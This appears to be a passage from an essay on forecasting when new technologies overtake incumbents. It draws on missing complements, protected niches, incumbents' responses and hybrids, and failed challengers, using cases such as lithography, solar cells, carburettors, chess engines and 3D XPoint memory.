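2. Find out whether the technology works with what users already have. If it works badly, as a motor did with line shafts, the missing complement will limit the benefit but need not stop sales. If it doesn't work at all, the complement is necessary. The answer can differ between groups of users.
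3. Give each missing necessary complement its own range of dates. The people who would have to supply it are a better source than the makers of the challenger.
4. Take the latest of these dates as the earliest possible market crossover.
5. Add time for users to switch. In lithography this took between one and four years after first sale when the complements were ready and the old generation had little room to improve. It took six when the old generation kept improving.

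For the 248 nm tool, the resist was the last necessary complement to arrive. If it became good enough in about 1995, step 5 adds about six years because the I-line was still improving. That puts the market crossover in 2001, three years later than the actual date of 1998. A three-year error is unsurprising because the six-year figure comes from a single contest. The example only illustrates the method, since a forecaster in 1988 would have had to guess when the resist would be good enough.

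A technology that needs several uncertain complements can expect a longer delay than one that needs only one of them. If a new technology needs three, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready by 2032, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.8³, or 51%. That chance would be higher if the same event, such as a large investment, could deliver all three.

Sometimes one complement is so far behind that progress elsewhere hardly matters. Adner and Kapoor gave the example of hydrogen fuel cells for cars. It made little difference whether the fuel cell itself needed four more years or eight, because a network to produce and deliver the hydrogen would take decades. They could therefore be fairly confident that hydrogen cars would not succeed soon, even though they could not say when.

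Official schedules for new technologies deserve suspicion. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that the lithography industry's roadmaps had scheduled new tools for mainstream use within three to five years. More often than not, the tools took twice as long, and many never reached mainstream use.

### Whether anyone could have known in advance

One objection is that people recognize the crucial complement only afterwards. Newport makes this point about factories in *On the Dynamo and Email*. Putting a small motor on each machine looks obvious now, but factories took decades to do it.

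Adner and Kapoor's study doesn't fully answer the objection, because both of its measures use information from after the launch. The article counts include articles from the first five years of sales, and the old generation's room to improve is measured by how much it later improved. Their experts agreed on which generations had faced serious problems, but by then they knew how nearly all the contests had ended.

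The G-line needed a new resist material, according to Adner and Kapoor's own history of the tools. They still class its complements as ready, because the trade journal published few articles about the difficulty. A forecaster applying their first question in 1978 could reasonably have predicted a long delay, but the G-line overtook the older technology in five years.

The 248 nm tool's resist problem, however, was publicly known four years before the first sale. A laboratory could measure how much light a resist absorbed without waiting for the market. Physical complements are probably easier to identify in advance than new ways of organizing work, which users may have to invent after they buy the technology.

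Even so, experts have been poor judges of when the problems would be solved, and sometimes of whether they could be. Sandia Lab News reports that EUV was voted down as a dead end and, two years later, voted the most probable solution. A forecaster should therefore keep the list of complements and revise the dates as evidence comes in. For the 248 nm tool, the yearly number of conference papers on resist problems would have been a useful signal. It was still rising six years after the tool went on sale, which was a good reason not to expect a crossover yet.

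## Finding who pays while the technology is behind

A technology that is behind improves only if someone pays for the work, and most customers won't, because they can buy the incumbent. A protected niche is a use or a source of funding that supports the challenger in the meantime. Three kinds of payer can provide one:

- Customers who value something the incumbent lacks, and accept worse performance to get it.
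- Governments that shelter the technology with subsidies or rules because they want what it might become.
- Research patrons, such as science agencies and corporate laboratories, who expect no product soon. Neural networks depended on them for years.

Investors can also cover losses for a while, but they are betting that customers will eventually cover the costs. The American oil company ARCO put more than $200 million into solar cells from 1977 and sold the business, which had never made a profit, in 1990.

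### Moving into a new use

*The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) compares technologies to species. A population that moves to a new habitat can evolve into a new species, even though the animals are the same when they arrive. Similarly, the decisive event for a technology is often its application to a new use, with little technical change at first. The new buyers have different criteria, which changes the direction of development, and their spending affects its pace. Levinthal's main example is radio. Heinrich Hertz built his apparatus to demonstrate electromagnetic waves in a laboratory, and others turned it into a telegraph for ships, which could not use cables.

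Adner and Levinthal later wrote a version for managers, in which they treat the choice of market as seriously as the technical work. For a forecaster, this means a challenger can start improving faster without a breakthrough first, simply because it is now sold to richer customers.

### Solar cells from satellites to rooftops

Bell Laboratories invented the silicon solar cell in 1954. It cost around $300 per watt, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites*, far too much for ordinary use. The US Navy planned to run its Vanguard satellite on batteries alone until Hans Ziegler, an Army engineer, got that decision reversed. Vanguard went up with solar cells in 1958.

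*Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet, 2012) reports that solar cells could compete in space even when their electricity cost more than $200 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). At $200 per kWh, a one-watt panel in sunlight 60% of the time produces about $1,050 worth of electricity a year. On the ground in a sunny place, it would produce about 2 kWh, worth 10 cents at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kWh. The space programme and the Department of Defense bought more than half of the world's solar cells in the 1960s and 1970s, but the American market was only 50 to 100 kilowatts a year, worth $5 million to $10 million.

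In 1973 the chemist Elliot Berman started a company for Exxon to make solar cells for use on Earth. His customers did not need the quality that satellites required, so he used silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected. He could sell his cells for about $20 per watt, compared with about $100 for space cells. Exxon's unmanned oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico became an early market. Solar power still cost far more than electricity from a power station, but the platforms had no such supply and had been running on lead-acid batteries that weighed several hundred pounds and cost more than $2,100 each.

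Telephone relay stations, remote homes and pocket calculators followed. By 1988 Japanese cells for use on Earth cost about ¥1,000 per watt, roughly $8 at the time, according to *Space Solar Power Review* (1988). That was less than a twentieth of the early Japanese cost, and production capacity had grown a thousandfold to about 10 megawatts a year. Nemet credits these uses with keeping the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy was cheap and governments had lost interest.

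Research funders also mattered. The United States spent over $1 billion on solar research between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, and nearly all of the 20 most important improvements date from that decade. Universities and government laboratories made 10 of 16 later advances in laboratory efficiency.

Household electricity was a much larger market, but solar power needed subsidies to enter it. Japan began subsidizing rooftop systems in 1994 and announced that the subsidy would decline to zero over ten years, so manufacturers could plan factories around the schedule. About 50,000 roofs had systems by 2000. Germany's law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar systems about €0.51 per kWh for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity.

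Generous support does not always make a technology cheaper. As the world's total solar capacity grew from 2 gigawatts to around 10, prices rose. Nemet attributes about half of the increase to more expensive materials and most of the rest to subsidized buyers who were willing to pay more.

Chinese firms expanded largely to supply the European market, with help from governments at home. China introduced its own national tariff in 2011 and by 2013 was installing more solar capacity than any other country. Module prices had fallen to about $0.80 per watt by then, and they fell to about $0.10 by 2024. World capacity reached 2 terawatts that year, double what it had been two years earlier, according to New Energy World's *Golden age* (2026).

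Researchers at MIT attribute about 60% of the fall in solar costs to policies that stimulated market growth. But subsidies couldn't have replaced the earlier niches, because in 1960 a subsidy large enough to put solar cells on ordinary roofs would have been far too expensive.

### Liquid-crystal displays without subsidized customers

A liquid-crystal display (LCD) uses small voltages to block light or let it through. The American television maker RCA demonstrated LCDs in 1968 and hoped they would lead to a television that could hang on a wall. The displays were far too slow and crude to compete with the cathode-ray tube, and RCA gave up on them in the 1970s.

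LCDs used very little power, however, and watch and calculator makers would pay for that. Early digital watches had light-emitting diodes, which drained the battery so quickly that the wearer had to press a button to see the time. In 1973 Seiko sold a watch with an LCD that was always on, and Sharp sold a pocket calculator with an LCD. Neither product needed colour or moving pictures. Makers of portable computers later wanted larger screens with many more pixels, and cathode-ray tubes were too bulky to use. Desktop monitors came next. By the end of 2007, LCD televisions were outselling cathode-ray sets worldwide, almost 40 years after RCA's demonstration.

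Britain's Ministry of Defence funded the work at the University of Hull that produced stable liquid crystals for LCDs, but no government paid people to buy LCD watches.

### Whether planned niches work

Some technologies have no such market. For these cases, *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, 1998) proposed strategic niche management. Organizers create a protected space, such as a trial of electric cars in one town, let people learn from using the technology there, and gradually remove the protection. Organizers should pay attention to what participants expect, who takes part, and what they learn about users and regulations as well as the equipment.

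In *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport*, Hoogma, Kemp and colleagues (2002) drew on 13 transport experiments and admitted that they had been "over-optimistic". The trials did less to bring about wider use than they had expected, and the effect took five years or more. Only organized car-sharing took off, and the Swiss cooperatives behind it needed seven years to reach 5,000 members. Users had started those cooperatives, whereas carmakers dominated an electric-car trial on the German island of Rügen and mainly wanted to test batteries.

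Hoogma and colleagues conclude that trials do better when they involve outsiders and question basic assumptions about how people travel. This is plausible, but they refined the hypothesis on the same cases they use to support it. Schot and Geels, in *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, reviewed ten years of research and acknowledged that people had mainly used the approach to evaluate projects afterwards, not to run them. The poor results therefore don't show that the method fails, though there is also no evidence that it works. They also concluded that niches rarely displace an incumbent without outside pressure on it, such as a change in energy prices or regulation.

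A failed trial can also mislead a forecaster. Hoogma and colleagues concluded that the experiments had revealed no real market for battery cars in private use. But buyers of camcorders, phones and laptops had been paying since the early 1990s for better lithium-ion batteries, and the battery is the most important component of such a car. Two decades after the study, carmakers were selling millions of battery cars a year.

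### Judging a niche

Three questions help a forecaster decide how far a niche can take a challenger.

**Is the niche large enough to fund the next improvement?** On solar's experience curve, the cost halves when cumulative output grows to about 6.2 times its starting level, so customers must buy 5.2 times everything made so far. After ten years at 100 kilowatts a year, makers of space cells would have produced 1 megawatt. Satellite builders would then have had to keep buying at that pace for another 52 years to halve the cost. Berman cut the cost by much more within a few years by changing the materials, which could not have been predicted from this calculation. The niche was also too small to pay for much research. American research spending in the decade from the mid-1970s averaged over $100 million a year, at least ten times the annual sales of space cells.

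An early market can leave a technology unsuited to the main market if the two need different things. This arguably happened to Sanyo's thin-film solar cells, which were made from amorphous silicon, a form with no regular crystal structure. The cells worked well under indoor lighting, and calculator sales made Sanyo the world's largest solar-cell manufacturer by 1986. But they converted less sunlight into electricity than crystalline cells and lost efficiency in strong light. Both are serious drawbacks on a roof, though they hardly matter in a calculator. NS Energy reports that cheaper versions of the original crystalline spacecraft cell made up 90% of the grid-connected home market between 1990 and 2004.

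Amorphous silicon might have failed on roofs even without the calculator niche, which may only have hidden its weakness. Either way, someone who extrapolated Sanyo's sales in 1986 would probably have wrongly expected amorphous silicon to become the leading solar cell.

People who take part in a trial can be just as unrepresentative. In the French city of La Rochelle, half of the people who tested electric cars decided to buy the one they had driven. The carmaker PSA Peugeot-Citroën expected other drivers to react similarly, but sales were disappointing. Drivers outside the trial had never had the chance to fit such a car into their daily routine.

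**Is there another niche within reach?** Selling to the present group of buyers should bring the challenger's price down to what a larger group will pay. Solar cells had a series of such groups, and each paid less per watt than the one before. Nemet calls solar fortunate because not every technology has niches that exist without government support.

If the next niche depends on policy, a forecaster should check when the support ends and who could cancel it. After 1980 the Reagan administration cut federal solar funding and reduced the staff of the national solar research institute from 950 to 350. Nemet thinks Japan's declining but predictable subsidy did more to encourage large factories than California's generous incentives of the early 1980s, which could disappear suddenly. Support can also last too long. Schot and Geels warn that a technology with too much protection may never face the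 demands of ordinary customers.

### Whether anyone could have found the niche in advance

These examples are easier to explain now than they were to predict. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, criticizes the method behind the 60% estimate for overlooking chance meetings of people and events. He thinks solar power would probably still be expensive without them. If he is right, even a complete list of niches in 1970 would not have been enough to predict how far solar would get.

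Berman's search supports part of this objection. He expected the US Coast Guard to be his main customer, but it declined to commit. He had to visit the platforms to learn that most had no power supply, because people at Exxon's headquarters did not know. But once there, he could compare the cost of a solar panel with the cost of replacing batteries without needing to know that rooftop solar would succeed decades later.

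A forecaster can do the same for the next niche, but probably not for the whole sequence. Before looking at the sales trend, they should write down who would buy the challenger as it performs now, what those buyers pay for their current alternative, and how many units they would buy. If they can't identify another group of buyers, they should assume that growth will slow once the present niche is full.

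## Allowing for the incumbent's response and for hybrids

A crossover date calculated from past rates assumes that the incumbent's makers will carry on as before. They may instead work harder on the old technology once they notice a threat, or build part of the challenger into it. Either response delays the performance crossover. Take an invented challenger at a quarter of the incumbent's performance, with improvement rates of 0.20 for the challenger and 0.06 for the incumbent:

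| Incumbent's response | Years to the performance crossover |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 |
| Its rate rises to 0.09 | 12.6 |
| It gains 30% once, from a borrowed component | 11.8 |
| Both | 15.0 |

If the incumbent's performance rises once by a fraction g, the challenger overtakes it ln(1 + g)/(k_C − k_I) years later, where k_C and k_I are the yearly exponential rates at which the challenger and the incumbent improve. A borrowed component that gives the incumbent such a gain therefore delays overtaking the longest when the two rates are close.

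### Whether sailing ships improved because of steam

Writers on innovation call the first response the sailing ship effect. S. C. Gilfillan wrote in *Inventing the Ship* (1935) that the sailing ship reached its finest form shortly before steamers replaced it, and he attributed this partly to the steamer. W. H. Ward named the effect in a 1967 article, and later authors repeated it as an established pattern.

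Sailing ships improved in the nineteenth century, but competition from steamships is not the only possible explanation. In *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913* (1988), the economic historian Knick Harley attributed the century's fall in shipping costs mainly to metal hulls and steam engines. Metal hulls could be used for sailing ships as well as steamships, and shipbuilders would have gained from putting sails on them even without competition from steam. Sailing ships were also improving before steamers could compete on the oceans. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda used ships' logs to show that British ships' speeds in moderate to strong winds rose by nearly a third in the decades after 1750.

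Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposed examples of the sailing ship effect and found it in neither. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, reviewed the maritime history and the quantitative evidence and concluded that the effect is "nowhere to be found" in the case that gave it its name. *Leader follower dynamics in real historical time* looks for a statistical link between the average tonnage of British steamships and sailing ships. An earlier working paper on the same question found no effect of steam on sail but some effect of sail on steam. Average tonnage is a poor measure here because it rises when small ships leave the fleet, even if nobody builds a better large one.

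Part of the dispute is about motive. *The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle* defines the effect as improvement that people intentionally seek because a competitor has appeared, and Howells also tested for a deliberate acceleration. A forecaster doesn't need to know the motive. Even if metal hulls were going to improve sailing ships anyway, the forecast had to include that improvement. But the criticism does rule out adding a few points to every incumbent's rate of improvement based on the sailing ship story.

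### Retreating to the customers who still prefer the old technology

An incumbent's makers can also choose to give up most of the market. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, distinguish racing, or improving the old technology to hold off the challenger, from retreat, or repositioning it for customers who still have a reason to prefer it. They argue that retreat can be a rational choice. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, repeats two of their examples. Hospitals kept one-way pagers because the low-powered signals interfered less with medical equipment, and many audiophiles still prefer vinyl records.

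An incumbent's retreat into a niche hardly changes the date of the market crossover, since the challenger takes the larger part of the market anyway, but it does limit the challenger's final share. A forecast that the old technology will fall to zero will be wrong as long as the niche remains, as it has for pagers in hospitals.

The old technology can also seem to improve when it hasn't, because the uses where it performs worst switch first. Suppose carburettors score 90 on some measure in small cars and 70 in large ones, and half of all models are small. The average is 80. If the large cars switch to a new fuel system first, the average for the remaining carburettors rises to 90, although no carburettor has changed. A trend fitted to those averages would wrongly suggest that carburettors were improving in response to the new system. Following the same models over time avoids this mistake.

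### Carburettors against electronic fuel injection

A carburettor uses the flow of air into an engine to draw in fuel. In electronic fuel injection, a computer calculates how much fuel to spray in. Furr and Snow (2024), in *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, studied the population of carburettor makers between 1979 and 1992, while injection was taking over. They summarize the main results in their INSEAD Knowledge article, *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*. Firms that concentrated on carburettors improved them faster than they had before injection appeared. Others built hybrids that combined a carburettor with parts of an injection system. Together these efforts slowed the adoption of injection by about 25%, or one year, and about 18% of car models kept carburettors for an extra year.

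Snow had called this late improvement a "last gasp" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008, and offered two explanations other than a burst of spending by frightened managers. The first is that carburettors disappeared earliest from the cars they suited least, which raised the average, and their makers could learn more by concentrating on the cars that were left. The second is that makers borrowed from the new technology, for example by adding electronic controls developed for injection. The 193 nm lithography tools gained better lenses from their intended successor in the same way.

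By 2012, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow were giving more weight to deliberate effort. They tested twenty years of data on the whole industry and described firms as active and innovative under threat. Some of the improvement may have been unrelated to injection, however. American fuel-economy standards took effect in 1978, just before the period the 2024 study covers, and gave carmakers a reason to make every engine more efficient.

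Firms that built hybrids seem to have done better afterwards. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that what these firms learned from injection also improved their existing products, and that those with better hybrids later made better injection systems. The 2024 study found that hybrid builders were also more likely to survive and to switch successfully. Their ordinary carburettors improved more slowly, though, presumably because the engineers were busy with the hybrids. These findings don't prove that building a hybrid helped firms survive, because capable firms may have been more likely both to attempt one and to survive without it.

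All this moved the date by a year. *How Long Did the Carburetor Hold Out Against Fuel Injection* (dstrohl, 2021) reports that injection had largely replaced the carburettor by the late 1980s, and gives 1991, 1994, 1999 and 2012 as candidates for the year of the last carburetted passenger vehicle. When an incumbent's makers are clearly responding, adding about a quarter to the expected length of the switch is a defensible first guess, but it is based on a single industry.

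### Speech recognition and computer chess

Two AI hybrids began in much the same way, when engineers replaced one component of a conventional system with a neural network.

Since the 1980s, speech recognition had relied on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, each a fragment of a speech sound. The system cut the audio into slices of about a hundredth of a second, and a statistical method called the Gaussian mixture model scored how well each slice fitted each state. The hidden Markov model then combined these scores with a pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences to find the most probable sentence. From about 2009, researchers replaced the mixture model with a neural network with several layers but kept the rest of the system. They also used the old system to label the network's training data.

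In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups compared conventional and hybrid systems in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. On one test of recorded telephone conversations, with 309 hours of training speech, the conventional system got 27.4% of words wrong, while the hybrid, with one new component, got 18.5% wrong. The conventional system needed about 2,000 hours of training speech, more than six times as much, to reach 18.6%.

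The hidden Markov model was replaced next. In 2018 Chung-Cheng Chiu and colleagues at Google reported a single network that turned audio directly into text. On voice searches it got 5.6% of words wrong, against 6.7% for Google's best conventional system. That system already used a neural network for scoring, so the single network had outperformed a hybrid.

Stockfish, a free chess program, searches ahead through millions of positions and evaluates them. Until 2020 it evaluated them with formulas that people had written and tuned. Its challenger, AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, used a large neural network to evaluate positions and choose which moves to explore. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times and lost 6 games. Leela Chess Zero, an open project built on the same design, beat Stockfish in the final of the main computer chess championship in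 2019 and again in early 2020.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. In the developers' test of 60,000 fast games, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the old one, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system. Stockfish had already won back the championship the month before, so the network extended its lead. The developers removed the last hand-written evaluation in 2023 but kept the conventional search.

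### Hybrids that last and hybrids that don't

In speech recognition, the hybrid was a step toward full replacement, while in chess it has been stable so far. The difference seems to come from what the old component does. The hidden Markov model matched sounds to words, which a larger network could learn to do from examples. Stockfish's search calculates what happens after specific moves, which a small network cannot do as reliably in one step.

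Intel's P6 processor of 1995 is another durable hybrid. Rival chips used simple instructions that they could carry out quickly, but customers had software written for Intel's complex ones. The P6 accepted the complex instructions and translated them into simple ones internally. INSEAD Knowledge's *Hybrid Technologies* describes it as having outlasted the disruption. The complex instructions were still useful because customers wanted to keep their software.

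Hybrids look less durable when they carry two complete sets of parts for one job, because the old parts only add weight and cost once the new ones can do the whole job. *The hybrid trap* (Suarez, Utterback and colleagues, 2018) mentions American radios of the 1960s that mixed transistors with vacuum tubes and weighed twice as much as all-transistor Japanese radios.

*Blocking and Bridging* models when hybrids obstruct a transition and when they help it, and finds that a hybrid must be introduced early to do either.

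A forecaster can therefore ask what the old part of a hybrid still does, whether the new part is getting better at it, and what it costs to keep both. If the pure challenger is closing the gap with the hybrid each year, the hybrid is probably temporary.

### Petrol-electric cars

Petrol-electric hybrids carry both an engine and an electric motor with a battery, so they look temporary by the duplication test. Suarez and colleagues thought they were temporary, and concluded from data on every hybrid model sold in the United States from the mid-1990s to 2015 that hybrids "never capture a significant portion of the market". At the time hybrids made up about 2% of American car sales. The researchers also blamed hybrids for distracting carmakers from electric cars, and pointed out that Toyota, the most successful maker of hybrids, still had no electric car on sale in 2017.

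The sales claim has not held up in the European Union:

| Share of new EU cars | January–October 2025 | January–October 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery only | 16.4% | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 9.2% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Other hybrids | about 35% | 36% | about 34% |
| Petrol or diesel only | 36.5% | 27.7% | 22.4% |

The ten-month figures come from Anews' *EU car registrations rise 2.6% in October* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026), and most of the October figures from GeekRadar's *Three in four new EU cars were electrified in October* (2026). (The year-earlier share for other hybrids and the last figure in the table are calculated from registrations.)

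Hybrids are the largest group, but the combination isn't necessarily stable. Registrations of hybrids without a plug grew 9.6% over the ten months, while those of battery cars grew about 50%. If battery cars keep gaining after petrol-only cars have shrunk to a small share, they will have to take sales from hybrids. Hybrids may also have helped battery cars gain buyers. Furr says in INSEAD Knowledge that many drivers of electric cars had previously owned a Toyota Prius, the best-known hybrid.

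The industry's figures for hybrids also include mild hybrids, in which a small motor only assists a petrol or diesel engine (Nedelea, 2026, *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October*).

### Scoring a hybrid

The forecaster should fix the rule for counting hybrids in advance, along with the performance measure. A workable default is to identify the incumbent's defining part and count a hybrid as a win for the challenger only if, without that part, the hybrid would still do the job at least as well as the best pure incumbent.

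The speech recognizers of 2012 fail the test because, without the hidden Markov model, they only score fragments of sound and don't produce words. Google's 2018 system passes. Stockfish fails if its defining part is the search. A hybrid car without a plug fails because all its energy comes from fuel, and a plug-in hybrid fails because it can't travel as far on its battery alone as a petrol car can on fuel.

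The removal rule gives no credit to a component that may have produced most of the recent progress. A component rule is fairer for judging whether research on the challenger was worthwhile. It counts a hybrid as a win for the challenger if the challenger's part puts the hybrid ahead of the best pure incumbent. By that rule, neural networks won in speech recognition by 2012, six years earlier than under the removal rule. Judging AI models that mix attention, the transformer's central mechanism, with other mechanisms will require the same choice between rules.

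For cars in the European Union, the two rules give market crossovers at least five years apart:

| Rule | Challenger | Incumbent | First full year in which the challenger sells more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Any car with an electric motor | Petrol or diesel only | 2024 at the latest |
| Removal | Battery cars | Any car with an engine | About 2029 or 2030 |

The first date follows from the 45.2% share of petrol and diesel cars in 2024, reported in European Rubber Journal's *Hybrid-electric cars remain ‘preferred choice’ with 34.5% market share*. Nearly all the other cars had some kind of electric drive. The second date is extrapolated from the ratio of battery cars to all other new cars, which grew by about 56% between the first ten months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The ratio reaches one in early 2029 at that pace, or in 2030 at the slower pace of 2024 to 2025. Purchase incentives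 helped the recent growth, so the real range is wider.

A third rule, common in headlines, leaves hybrids out. Battery cars first outsold petrol-only cars in December 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *EVs just outsold petrol cars in EU for first time ever* (2026). In October 2026 they outsold petrol and diesel cars combined by nearly 70,000. But over the first ten months of 2026 they were still about 400,000 behind, too many to make up in November and December at October's pace. The first full year in which battery cars outsell petrol and diesel combined is therefore more likely to be 2027.

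## Telling a late challenger from one that will never overtake

When a challenger misses its forecast date, it is hard to tell whether it will overtake later or never. It helps to study technologies that lost despite rich backers and confident forecasts. The four below all come from computing, where incumbents improved unusually fast, so a fast-improving incumbent is probably a less common cause of failure in general than it is among these cases.

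### Superconducting computers

In the late 1950s several firms worked on the cryotron, a switch made from two superconducting wires, which carry current without resistance when cold enough. By 1961 General Electric had a cryotron memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time, according to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016). The company gave up within about a year because silicon worked at room temperature and looked easier to mass-produce. IBM, which once had 100 people working on cryotrons, stopped in 1965.

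IBM then tried the Josephson junction, which has a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors and can switch in less than a billionth of a second. The US National Security Agency wanted faster computers for breaking Soviet codes, and from late 1972 it paid about a quarter of the costs. At its peak in the early 1980s the programme employed around 125 people and cost about $20 million a year.

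In 1980 IBM asked the physicist Emerson Pugh to forecast how Josephson and silicon technology would develop over the next 15 years. His team estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. But silicon circuits had shrunk further than anyone had hoped when the programme began, and Josephson switches sometimes failed to reset between steps. At the end of the year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the programme. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, suspected that the technology was good but badly managed, and he got two years to find out whether he was right.

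Pugh repeated the study in 1983, and even on the most optimistic estimates the Josephson chip was less competitive than before. Fixing the reset problem would have slowed the chips. Physics Today reported in 1986 that the cache, the small fast memory a processor needs beside it, had also proved difficult to design. IBM cancelled the programme in September 1983, after spending roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars.

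A threefold lead over today's incumbent matters less when the challenger has no product, because the incumbent can improve while the challenger is being developed. If silicon speed had grown 20% a year (an invented rate), it would have tripled in six years and increased sixfold in about ten.

Japan's government funded its own programme from 1981 to 1989. Fujitsu built a simple Josephson processor 25 times faster than its silicon counterparts, according to Tech Monitor, but the programme ended with the same conclusion as IBM's. Josephson junctions are still used in extremely sensitive magnetic sensors for astronomy and epilepsy research.

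### Magnetic bubble memory

Bubble memory stores data as tiny magnetized spots in a thin film. It keeps data when the power is off, as a disk does, but has no moving parts to wear out. After Bell Laboratories' work became public in 1969, Texas Instruments, IBM, Hitachi and other large firms started their own projects, according to Nyce's *First Use of Bubble Memory in Computers* (2023). The industry spent an estimated $1 billion on research, according to the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I*.

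Digital Design's *Magnetic Bubble Memories* (1977) predicted that the technology would replace magnetic disks and drums. It also reported a forecast by Andrew Bobeck, one of the inventors, who extrapolated from the growth in storage density since 1973 to 50 million bits per square centimetre in 1980 and 400 million in 1985. He expected chips to hold 100 million bits by 1985. The chips on a board in the museum's collection hold 1 million bits each, and even the larger 4-million-bit chips held only one twenty-fifth of what he forecast.

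Bobeck's forecast might not have been enough even if it had come true. An eightfold gain in density in five years is about 52% a year, and the capacity of 8-inch disk drives was growing by about 50% a year. Density and capacity are different measures, but when growth rates are this close, the crossover formula gives no useful date.

Bubble memory cost far more per megabyte than disk storage. In 1977 Texas Instruments charged $500 for an extra 20,000 bytes of bubble memory in its portable terminals, or $25,000 per megabyte. The small disk drive of 1981 cost $200 per megabyte. Bubble memory could still sell to someone who needed only 20,000 bytes, because that much cost $500 and the whole disk drive cost $2,000.

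Early production runs of bubble memory yielded too few working chips, and the materials cost more than those in ordinary memory chips. The price per bit never fell below that of floppy disk drives, according to ChipsEtc's *Texas Instruments bubble memory module (1977)*, a collector's page. Texas Instruments, National Semiconductor and Rockwell left the business in 1981, and Intel sold its bubble business in 1986, according to the same page. Bubble memory survived for a while in machine-tool controllers, military aircraft and satellites, where ruggedness mattered more than price.

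### 3D XPoint

In 2015, Intel and the memory maker Micron announced 3D XPoint, which they said was up to 1,000 times faster than flash, the storage used in phones and solid-state drives. It was meant to fill the gap between flash and DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, which loses its data without power. Micron expected to sell it at half the price of DRAM and five times the price of flash, according to TechPowerUp's *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory & Looks to Sell Factory*.

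The first products were solid-state drives, which shipped in 2017. They were faster than flash drives, but far less than 1,000 times faster. The memory analyst Jim Handy explained in EEJournal's *Micron Bails, Intel Does Optane Alone* that even a memory with no delay would make such a drive only about six times faster, because the standard connection to the computer takes up most of the time. Intel's alternative was to plug the memory in beside the DRAM, but processors that supported this came two generations late, and the modules didn't go on sale until 2019.

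Handy had seen the cost problem from the start. In 2015 he showed a slide explaining that the memory would not sell in volume until it was cheaper than DRAM, and that it had to sell in volume to get that cheap. Handy (2019), *3D XPoint Market Update*, reprints the slide. Handy (2017) thought that only Intel could afford the early losses, because it could recover them by selling more expensive processors.

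Then DRAM prices fell 59% between January 2018 and the first half of 2019. A product that stayed at half of DRAM's January 2018 price would have become about a fifth more expensive than DRAM. Flash was getting cheaper too, as makers stacked its cells in layers.

In the first three quarters of 2020, Intel took in $298 million from the memory business it called Optane and lost $473 million on it, according to figures Blocks and Files took from Intel's filings. Micron left the business in 2021. Intel followed in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of unsold stock, as Smith (2022) reported in *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business*. Gwennap, in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*, puts the earlier losses at an estimated $7 billion. Optane suited some database servers that needed very large memories, but there were too few of them to use a factory's full capacity.

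### Why they lost

| Challenger | Incumbent improved as fast | Ceiling lower than hoped | Expected need never came | Too little production to cut costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryotron | Main cause | | | |
| Josephson junction | Main cause | Contributed | Contributed | |
| Bubble memory | Main cause | | | Contributed |
| 3D XPoint | Contributed | Contributed | Contributed | Main cause |

These entries are judgements, and people who were there disagree about them. Mody found that all the Josephson veterans he spoke to now think IBM was right to cancel the project, but some blame the memory cells, others the reset problem, and others silicon's progress. The causes also reinforce each other. When DRAM became cheap, Intel lost the customers whose orders would have brought down the cost of 3D XPoint.

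The "expected need" in the table is the need for a replacement once the incumbent reaches its physical limit. Forecasts of that limit can be badly wrong, as they were for flash. Electronic Design's *What’s the Difference Between All Those Emerging Memory Technologies?* recounts that in 2003 Intel said flash could not shrink below 65 nanometres and planned to move to a new kind of memory. A year later Intel expected flash to reach 35 nanometres. In 2007 researchers at Toshiba made an 11-nanometre cell, having already found a way to stack cells vertically so that they no longer had to shrink. The industry has expected flash and DRAM to reach their limits for over two decades. A forecaster whose crossover date depends on the incumbent reaching a limit is therefore making a forecast about the incumbent, and should check how often people have overcome its predicted limits before.

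### Signs that were visible beforehand

**The gap stopped closing.** Pugh's two studies, done three years apart, showed this for Josephson chips. For 3D XPoint, the analyst David Floyer warned in SiliconANGLE (2017), within months of the first shipments, that flash was cheaper and that the price difference would grow. Intel went on to lose money on 3D XPoint for five more years.

**The target date kept receding.** Mody quotes the historian David Brock's description of Josephson computing as "always just a few years from realization". HPCwire's *How the US Could Achieve Superconducting Supercomputing in Five Years* (2014) appeared 31 years after IBM stopped its Josephson work. A forecaster can measure the slippage and adjust for it. Suppose that in 2000 a technology's backers promise it for 2005, and in 2004 they promise it for 2007. The target has slipped by half a year per year. If that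 continues, the remaining three years will take 3/(1 − 0.5), or six. If the target slips by a full year every year, the technology never arrives.

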